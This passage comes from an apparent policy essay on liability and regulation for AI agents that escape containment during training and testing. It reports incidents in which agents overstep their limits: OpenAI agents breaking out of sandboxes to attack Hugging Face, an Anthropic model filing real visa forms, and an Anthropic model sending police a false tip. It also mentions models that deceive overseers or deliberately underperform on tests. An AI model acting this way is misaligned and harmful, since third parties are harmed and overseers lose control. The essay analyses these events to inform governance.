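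Two parts of that definition are difficult for the victim of a break-in to meet. First, the harm must be physical, and copying data is not, although shutting down a hospital's computers could lead to physical harm. Second, the risk must remain even when everyone is careful, so the doctrine fits best where containment is least reliable. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents, which suggests that ordinary care is enough and that negligence is the right claim. OpenAI's experience helps the claimant more, because its agents soon got through the package service again after engineers had rebuilt it.

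### Product liability and models that nobody has sold

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, often without proof of carelessness. It is a poor fit for escapes during testing because the model may not yet be a product. For example, under the AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, a claimant alleging a defective design must normally prove that a reasonable alternative was available "at the time of sale or distribution", according to the text on congress.wiki. An internal research model has not been sold or distributed, so there is no such time. OpenAI did sell a version of the other model in the Hugging Face attack, but the version that took part lacked the product's filters and instructions.

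The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This will help a consumer whose files a commercial agent destroys. It would not have helped Hugging Face:

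- Only people can claim, and not companies.
- The directive covers the destruction or corruption of data, but not copying, and it leaves out data used for professional purposes.
- A manufacturer avoids liability by proving that it had neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, then withdrew it. The 2026 incidents have revived the argument. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gap left by the withdrawal with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who favours a renewed European approach. Jahangir includes harm done during testing among the open questions.

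### Computer-misuse law and intent

If an employee had broken into Hugging Face's servers, the case would be simple. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and a victim with losses of at least $5,000 can usually sue. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires that the offender intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised.

An AI system is not a legal person, so a court has to find intent in the company or its staff. OpenAI's staff wanted their agents to solve hacking exercises, and nobody there meant them to attack Hugging Face. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that the company knew its agents were "running amok". Even if that is true, such knowledge is closer to recklessness than to intending a particular break-in. For some offences, recklessness about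 the damage is enough, but the access must still be deliberate. The claim would be much stronger against a developer that learned its agents were inside someone's network and left them running.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) sets out a case for new offences, requiring no guilty mind, for developers whose agents create risks to society as a whole. It compares these offences with British law on chemicals that get into waterways. Such an offence would cover an accidental escape, but it would also convict a developer that had done everything it reasonably could to prevent one. On 30 September, several US senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

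### The claims that followed the 2026 escapes

Hugging Face, the victim with the best claim, has chosen not to sue. Instead, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power for cyber defence and for complete records of what the agents did. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when Jacobs (2026) described them in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. Delangue said that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the desire for long court battles with the largest AI developers, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian report on a CNN interview. The same report said there was no word of a criminal investigation into OpenAI.

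A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September, asking the court to bar the company's agents from other people's computers and to order changes to its development practices. Nobody had broken into LASST's own systems, but it says the attack on Hugging Face harmed it by forcing it to divert resources to educating regulators and the public, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so LASST's has some chance of succeeding. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

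In August a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama then subpoenaed the company (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026), and California sued it on 16 November. California alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its development, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

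The penalties in the California case would be small for a company of OpenAI's size. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). That would come to about $200,000 if the court counted each of the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI reported to the state, or $44 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,600 automated actions against Hugging Face. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a court order to change the company's practices, which could include a direct requirement for containment.

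OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit singles out the company over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That would be a weak defence in a negligence case. Hand also decided *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Hand found the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. California's attorney general calls the attack "the predictable result" of OpenAI's internal culture. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the complaint cites nearly a decade of the company's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which would make it hard for OpenAI to argue that the danger was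 unforeseeable.

### Weil's case for punishing near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability should be the main way to govern AI. He starts from the claim that training and running advanced systems imposes risks on other people that developers don't pay for, which economists call a negative externality. He prefers strict liability to negligence partly because it is easier to apply, since a jury doesn't have to decide what careful AI development looks like. He also thinks it gives developers a better incentive. Negligence rewards them for adopting well-established precautions, whereas strict liability gives them a reason to invent new ones, because they pay for the harm from every escape.

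Strict liability alone cannot deal with a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or stops the courts from functioning. Weil would therefore make developers pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages (damages beyond what compensates the victim). Courts would award them after a smaller accident that could easily have been far worse.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion. Split among the hundred victims, this gives each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

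The July escape is a natural candidate for this treatment, since agents that could take over several clusters at Hugging Face might have reached something more dangerous. But the award depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and another at 0.002%, the damages are $2 billion by the first estimate and $20 million by the second. Weil accepts that this is a formidable problem, but replies that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, before anything has gone wrong.

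Weil's proposal also conflicts with existing law. American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and have never based them on harm that didn't happen. The US Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. In Weil's example they are 200 times the compensation. He thinks state courts could change the first two rules, but that legislation is more likely.

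Some legislators have started moving towards strict liability. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, would make frontier developers liable for catastrophic harm without proof of negligence, a defect or an absence of human control. According to the institute's own summary, the bill would also void contracts that make others cover a developer's liability, so a developer could not pass the cost of a catastrophe to an outside testing company such as Irregular. A break-in like July's would probably not be catastrophic enough for the bill to apply. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

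The SAFE AI Act, a US House discussion draft that also contains much wider regulation, comes closest to the case of an escaped system. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Liability based on what a model did, and to whom, could cover an unintended break-in by a test model that had never been sold. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

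### Hidden causes and deterred research

A victim can sue only if it knows that it was harmed and who is responsible. Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it only when OpenAI told it, and the first two victims Anthropic contacted had not noticed anything. If victims discover only one escape in four, a developer that compensates every victim who sues will pay for only a quarter of the harm.

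Responsibility may also be divided among several parties. In Irregular's exercises, a developer ran the model, the testing company's environment was open to the internet, and the victim may have had weak security. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, proposes tracing such harm through the human choices behind it, from the goal that developers set to the monitoring after release. Under his approach, a developer remains responsible for known kinds of failure even if it could not have predicted the particular output, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*. This addresses the excuse that the model acted unpredictably, but a court still has to decide each party's share of the damages.

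Ramakrishnan worries most that the threat of lawsuits will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks that nobody yet understands well. The 2026 cases make this plausible. California's complaint relies on incidents that OpenAI itself reported, and Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, which no outsider could have done. Strict liability would weaken the incentive a company might have not to investigate, because it could no longer defend itself by saying it didn't know. Companies would still have a reason not to disclose what they found, since victims often can't sue until someone tells them what happened. A duty to report escapes would address that problem better than any liability rule.

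Developers may also give up useful research along with the dangerous kind. Weil answers that strict liability stops only projects whose risks exceed their benefits to the developer and its customers, and that governments should directly subsidise research with wider benefits. This is a fair answer for commercial products, but it is less convincing for tests like ExploitGym, which exist partly to warn the public and earn the developer little.

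### When the harm is larger than the firm

The hardest objection to answer is arithmetical. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year. A barrier that costs $300 million a year would halve the risk, saving society $500 million a year, so it is clearly worth having.

The firm can lose only the $10 billion it owns, so its expected loss is 1% of that, or $100 million a year. The barrier would reduce this loss by $50 million, so the firm will not spend $300 million on it. Changing from negligence to strict liability makes no difference, because the court can collect no more than $10 billion under either.

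The barrier would pay for itself only if the firm were worth at least $60 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic are worth far more than that, so for them the problem begins with much larger disasters, while smaller developers would face it in smaller ones.

Weil's punitive damages could close the gap if near misses are common. The firm already bears $100 million of the $1 billion yearly risk, so the damages must average $900 million a year to cover the rest. If the firm has a 50% chance of a near miss each year, a court could charge it $1.8 billion for each one. A barrier that halved the chance of both near misses and catastrophes would then save the firm $500 million a year, the same amount it saves society. But if the yearly chance of a near miss is only 5%, the damages would have to be $18 billion, which the firm could not pay. Weil acknowledges that his scheme works badly when developers expect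 few near misses.

It also works badly if developers can prevent the near misses without reducing the larger danger, for example by fixing only the faults that cause embarrassing small accidents. Weil would therefore award these damages only to the extent that the cheapest precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the large one. Escapes often meet this condition. In September, an OpenAI agent used a gap in the network to ask a chatbot trivial questions, and closing that gap would also have stopped an agent trying to attack something.

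### Compulsory insurance and a nuclear-style pool

Lawmakers could instead require the firm to insure against the whole $100 billion. A fair premium would be $1 billion a year without the barrier and $500 million with it, so the firm would buy the barrier. This works only if the insurer can judge how good the barrier is and adjusts the premium accordingly, because the barrier would save the firm nothing if the premium were flat.

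Partial cover gives the firm less reason to pay for the barrier. If the firm has to insure only the first $20 billion, the barrier saves it $100 million in premiums and $50 million in its own expected losses, still well short of the barrier's cost.

| Arrangement | What the barrier saves the firm each year | Does it pay for a $300 million barrier? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $50 million | No |
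| Compulsory cover for $20 billion | $150 million | No |
| Compulsory cover for $100 billion | $500 million | Yes |
| Punitive damages, with a near miss every two years on average | $500 million | Yes |
| Equal pool of ten firms, capped at $20 billion | $10 million | No |

Insurers may be unwilling to promise $100 billion for a risk with almost no history. Under Weil's proposal, their refusal would amount to a ban on deployment for any developer that could not set aside enough capital itself. Weil would also require insurance for training. That requirement matters more for containment because a model can be dangerous before its release. OpenAI's internal research model was still unreleased when it helped attack Hugging Face.

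The nuclear industry faced the same shortage of insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, an American operator now buys $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $160 million per reactor. The Act caps the industry's liability at the combined total, roughly $16 billion.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends a liability regime for AI similar to the one for nuclear power. Developers would be strictly liable for certain critical accidents, nobody else would be liable, and the law would cap the amount. The paper argues that a cap makes the risk insurable and gives up little, because a company's assets already limit what it can pay. Weil rejects this model, arguing that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily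 capable AI system safe. He therefore thinks developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

Suppose ten firms like the invented one form a pool, and each agrees to pay $2 billion after an accident at any of them. Victims can then collect $20 billion, twice what one firm could pay alone. But the firm that causes the accident pays only $2 billion, so the barrier saves it $10 million a year, less than it did without the pool.

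The other nine firms save $90 million between them, which gives them a reason to inspect their rival. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants. If each firm contributed $6 billion, the barrier would save the ten firms $300 million a year in total, enough to cover its cost, and an accident would not bankrupt any of them. The firm installing the barrier would still save only $30 million of that, so the pool would need either the power to make members install barriers or a way to share the cost.

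## Laws and bills that bear on containment

A legislature can require containment, so that it does not depend on how much a developer expects to lose in court. None of the main AI laws in the European Union, California and New York yet requires it for models in training. The EU comes closest, with one line about sandboxes in a voluntary code. California and New York mainly require developers to publish a safety plan and follow it.

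### The European Union's line about sandboxes

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires these companies to evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article doesn't mention sandboxes or isolation. Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, lists models "making copies of themselves" among the possible risks, but recitals only help courts interpret the duties.

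The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is more specific, and its measures against insider threats cover models as well as staff. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists four that the Code requires. These are background checks, staff training, checks for tampering with training data, and sandboxes around models to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's control.

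That purpose is narrower than containment, because an agent can do harm outside its sandbox without copying its weights. The security measures also don't apply to every model. According to an example framework from METR (2025), a developer can skip them for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

Companies may ignore the Code if they can show in another way that they comply with the Act, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Signatories accept that they should manage risks during development as well as after release. They run lighter evaluations at set points during development, but need to complete a full risk assessment only before putting the model on the market. They also reassess their safety framework if an incident or near miss suggests that it gives inadequate protection. If a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes copying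 itself out of the company's systems, they have five days to send the EU's AI Office a first report.

The Act may not cover the models that most need containing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI's internal research model, which did most of the damage in July, might fall under that exception. GPT-5.6 Sol would be less likely to qualify, because OpenAI was already selling a version of it.

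The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Published plans in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, and to follow it. The framework must cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months.

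Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control. July's attack involved conduct of this kind, but its known harm was far below either threshold.

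A developer breaks the law if it publishes a promise, such as to test every agent in an isolated sandbox, and doesn't keep it. A developer that made no such promise can legally skip those tests, provided that its framework covers the required topics.

How these laws affect containment depends heavily on what each developer writes in its own framework. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet its duties under SB 53 and the EU Code. The framework covers models deployed to outsiders and, "in some cases", the risk that internal models circumvent oversight. It lists loss of control as a risk but describes most of its risk levels for loss of control as exploratory.

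OpenAI (2026) says its separate Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the legal requirements. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, objects that SB 53 does not cover this framework, which contains the stricter promises. One of them is to stop further development of a model that reaches critical capabilities. If the campaign is right, OpenAI could break that promise without risking a fine for departing from its legal framework.

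SB 53 also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The September incident, in which an agent asked another company's chatbot for the capital of France, probably did not have to be reported under either rule. OpenAI has nevertheless reported about 80 losses of control to the state.

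New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though a ban on deployment would not have prevented an escape during training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the rest close to California's law. Developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident, and the state is setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services.

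### The White House accord and directive

The US government has relied mostly on voluntary promises. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to create a scheme for developers to share models with the government before release. According to the KANW radio interview *Trump's AI review order raises questions about federal oversight* (2026), the order forbids officials from turning the scheme into a licensing system. In September, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) noted that the resulting framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents caused by unreleased models.

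On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI, which the administration prefers to call "super intelligence". The companies promised controls to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They also promised internal checks, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. The accord is not a law, and it sets no common test that auditors must use, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

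The administration took a harder line ten days later, after Anthropic reported that one of its models had misused a government website. The model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a form, but the copy failed to load, so it found the real form on the State Department's site and submitted that instead, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

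The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, responded on 9 October by directing all AI companies to immediately disclose incidents involving their models, repair the harm and introduce safeguards to prevent a recurrence. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," the task force said. But the full statement, published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), cites no statute and sets no penalty. *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that the head of the task force was still considering mandatory reporting requirements a week later. This suggests that the directive has little legal force of its own.

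"Immediately" also does not specify when the time limit starts. In July, another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. If the time limit starts at detection, a developer that rarely checks its records can take months to detect an incident and still comply.

In November, task force officials urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian report citing Bloomberg. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes the relief as protection for companies when AI-driven attacks overwhelm their defences. Such relief would help victims such as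 Hugging Face more than the developers whose agents attack them.

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said after the 3 December meeting that the companies that signed the accord would hire outside auditors and announce a process for keeping models from accessing systems in unexpected ways, both by the end of the year. The companies are also to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.

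### The federal containment practices

The most detailed official advice on containment is voluntary. On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies published NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Developers should:

- give agents only the access that their task needs, and limit network access to an approved list of destinations through a monitored gateway;
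- use computing environments once and then discard them, where possible, and restrict communication between agents to intended channels;
- block routes by which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored;
- attack their own controls before relying on them, using both people and AI systems.

Developers should start or resume a run only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should confirm that the monitors, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident.

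OpenAI's July incident is a good test of this advice. Discarding each environment after use and separating the agents would have made the message board much harder to maintain. Checking the rebuilt package service more thoroughly might have delayed the restart on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

The agencies also define a "control incident" much more broadly than California defines a critical safety incident. It covers any significant uninstructed action that compromises the limits an operator has set, even if it affects nobody outside the company. September's breach easily fits this definition. A separate category covers near misses. If an outsider tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it does not count as the main cause of a control incident.

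### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI has further obligations that no other developer shares. In October 2025 it made 20 concessions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware so that they would accept its conversion into a public benefit corporation, a business that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The most relevant concession requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

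A committee of the nonprofit that controls the corporation oversees these decisions and can halt the release of a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. The corporation must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission.

These promises determine who decides and for what reasons, but do not require any particular barrier. They could still matter a great deal for containment, because if the mission alone had governed the decision on 27 June, the cost of interrupting the evaluation would have been a weak reason to continue. Not For Private Gain notes, however, that OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee may stop a training run as well as a release. The company also has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier sandbox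 failures.

| Source of the duty | Who it covers | Who enforces it, and the maximum fine | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk on the EU market | European Commission; 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Reduction of systemic risk; sandboxes only under the voluntary Code |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | State attorney general; $1 million per violation | A published plan that the developer follows |
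| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same developers | State attorney general; $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | A published plan that the developer follows |
| White House directive | All AI companies | No penalty named | Disclosure, repair and new safeguards after an incident |
| OpenAI's 2025 commitments | OpenAI | Attorneys general of California and Delaware; no set fine | Safety decisions based on the mission alone |

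### Three proposals in Congress

Three proposals before Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to the comparison by Hashim, Irwin and Ford. They differ in how early the regulator could act and what standard it would apply.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let a regulator block a model it judged dangerous, but it would set no binding federal safety standards. Until the regulator acted, a developer would have no federal containment rule to follow, so preventing harm would depend on the regulator learning of the danger in time.

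Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. This would constrain products much more than training. Problems with the internal model that attacked Hugging Face went on for months without any release for a regulator to approve. An approval rule could still improve containment if the regulator asked how the developer had contained the model during training, because a developer with a bad record would risk being refused approval.

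Of these laws and bills, the SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would regulate AI development the most. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see unreleased models, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such limits could make containment easier because developers test a barrier with the models they already have, and those tests are a better guide to whether it will hold the next model when that model is only slightly more capable.

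Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures have an 18-month delay, so they would not apply until mid-2028 even if the bill became law in January 2027. The current Congress ends on 3 January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that AI mattered considerably to voters in the midterms, but that it is unclear what form legislation will take.

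Any of these regulators would need far more staff than the department now has for this work. Its AI testing centre has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). None of the proposals would override stronger state laws, so a state could write its own containment rule without waiting for Congress.

### Prescribing the barrier or the result

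A containment rule can require a specific barrier, such as "Run every agent in a virtual machine with no direct internet connection." It can instead require a result, such as "No agent may reach a computer outside the approved boundary," and leave developers to decide how to achieve it.

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes mostly follow the first approach. Their biosafety levels run from 1 to 4, and Anthropic loosely modelled its own safety levels on them. At level 3, which laboratories use for tuberculosis, workers enter through two self-closing doors and air flows inwards. At level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, workers wear suits with their own air supply or handle the microbes inside sealed cabinets, and the laboratory filters its exhaust air and decontaminates its waste.

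This approach works because people usually know what a microbe can do before it arrives, including whether it spreads through the air and which filters stop it. An inspector can then check the doors, airflow and filters without waiting for anyone to fall ill. With a new AI model, the developer has to choose a containment level before knowing how capable the model is, which raises the testing dilemma again.

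A list of barriers can also leave an escape route open. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a high-containment site at Pirbright in England and infected nearby cattle. Investigators concluded that it had probably leaked from old drains shared by two organisations on the site. OpenAI's package service was a similar weakness. The company had sandboxes in July, so it would have complied with a rule that only required them.

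A law that prescribes a result needs a way to test for it, as the rules for nuclear containment buildings show. American regulations require an essentially leak-tight barrier around a reactor, and operators may build it from steel or concrete. To test it, they pump in air to the highest pressure expected in the worst accident the design allows for, then measure how much escapes. A typical limit is 0.1% of the air's mass a day.

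This test depends on calculating the greatest load and measuring the leak. Neither is possible yet for an AI system, and the load on the barrier grows as models become more capable. The size of a leak is also a poor guide to its harm. Losing a thousandth of the air releases only a little radioactivity, but a thousandth of a company's data might include a password that gives access to the rest.

Both comparisons fail most seriously because AI agents can search for flaws in their containment, and pathogens and steam cannot. Suppose a barrier has one weak spot in 10,000 places. A microbe that hits one place at random has a 0.01% chance of finding it. A thousand agents that split up the places, try ten each and share their results are certain to find it. A flaw that a laboratory could tolerate for years may therefore be found in an afternoon in a training cluster. NIST tells developers to expect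 that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

The biosafety approach is still useful against ordinary lapses such as the open connections in Irregular's exercises, which a required check before each test would have caught. Prescribed barriers also give smaller developers clear instructions. But a developer can install every barrier on the list and stop looking for other problems, and a list for AI will go out of date faster than one for tuberculosis.

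A drafter can combine a short list of minimum barriers with a required result that the developer has to test by attack. NIST's voluntary practices already do this. The EU Code also leaves some room for it, since it recognises that a developer may achieve equal or better safety by other means.

### A sample rule and the September breach

A rule that prescribed a result and a test might read:

> While a developer trains or tests an agent, the agent must be unable to send data beyond a boundary that the regulator has approved. Before a run, and after any change to a service that crosses the boundary, the developer must attack the boundary with its most capable model and show that an alert stops the run within five minutes. If data crosses the boundary, the developer must stop the run and tell the regulator within 24 hours of the first alert, whether or not anyone suffers harm.

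OpenAI's September breach would have violated the rule in the first sentence because the agent's queries reached an outside chatbot, but it might not have violated the virtual-machine rule above, since the agent had no direct connection and went through a supporting service.

The second sentence might have prevented the breach. The gap was a misconfiguration, and IANS reports that when OpenAI attacked its own infrastructure afterwards, it found more of them, along with previously unknown software flaws. A practice alarm would also very probably have revealed that the automatic stop did not work. With a working stop, the run would have ended at most 23 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, even if the system had waited for the reviewer (15 minutes for the alert, three for the reviewer and five for the stop). Instead, the run continued for more than two hours.

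The third sentence would have required a report that SB 53 probably did not. But its 24-hour period begins with an alert, and there was no alert in Anthropic's incidents, so the period would never have started. A developer could also avoid the duty by monitoring less. The rule would need to require monitoring too, or start the period when a competent monitor would have noticed the incident.

Developers would have other objections. Researchers change their environments constantly, so a new attack after every change could be slow and expensive unless the attacks ran continuously, as OpenAI's now do. The rule could also obstruct tests that need the open internet, such as some of those at the UK's AI Security Institute, unless the regulator approved a wider boundary for them. The most capable model available before a run may also be weaker than the one the run produces.

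The penalty is harder to decide. A large fine for every breach would give developers a strong reason to hide even trivial ones like September's. A regulator could instead fine developers for failing to test, stop or report, and reserve heavier penalties for repeated breaches of the same kind. September's breach might have qualified for a heavier penalty because it was OpenAI's second through a supporting service in less than three months.

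## Enforcing containment on every developer

The sample rule would have to cover every developer whose agents could do serious harm, because it would do little good if it covered only those that were already careful. Inspectors would have to be able to tell whether developers complied, and developers would have to lose more by breaking the rule than they gained. Even then, a careful developer might fall behind rivals in countries with no such rule.

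In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to SmarterX, an AI education company, the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as preparation in case one becomes necessary. A government would need many of the same tools to enforce containment, because pacing development and enforcing containment both require knowing what developers are running.

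### Developers and models that a threshold misses

Frontier AI laws mostly apply to developers based on their revenue or the computing they use for training. The July draft of Representative Trahan's bill, *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A company can count as a frontier developer under the draft once training has started, even if it hasn't released anything.

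An Nvidia H100 processor can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 30,000 processors about three months and cost about $140 million at $2 per processor-hour.

A company that stops at 9 × 10²⁵ operations stays outside the law with a model that is probably almost as capable as one just over the threshold. As training methods improve, developers can also build more capable models without reaching the threshold. If they need a third as much computing each year to reach the same capability, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about two years and cost about $14 million. Revenue thresholds have a different gap, since a laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it sells anything.

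A rule for companies that train models does not cover companies that only test them, such as Irregular. Lawmakers could put the duty on whoever runs the agent, or hold developers responsible for the testers they hire. Internal research models are another gap, at least under the EU's AI Act.

These gaps differ from place to place. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that governments disagree on scope and key definitions.

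Lawmakers could instead decide which developers to regulate by what their agents can do. Any developer whose training run passed a low threshold, say 10²⁴ operations, would have to give the agent a standard hacking test, and the full containment duties would apply only above a set score. A small company with a harmless model would pay for one test. But the testing dilemma applies here too, since developers would need a decent barrier to run even that test, and a model that detected the test might deliberately score low.

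### Why containment ends when the weights are public

Some developers publish their model weights, so anyone can download and run the model. The developer can't control the environment in which others run it. A user can run it without a sandbox or monitor, and a central stop like OpenAI's Control Room works only on computers the developer runs. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies, even if a court later fines the developer.

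A containment rule therefore has to apply before the model is published. The developer would keep the model contained until tests showed that its risks would be tolerable without containment. This standard is harder to meet than the one for a commercial product, which a company can release to a few customers and withdraw if problems appear.

Few people in the industry want to ban open models. These models let outsiders study AI and build on it without a large company's permission, and an open letter in July defended that tradition. Anthropic did not sign the letter, but said three days later that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models (Willison, 2026). *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) notes that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and customise. A test that models had to pass before publication, and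 could realistically fail, would in effect ban those that failed.

### What an inspector could check

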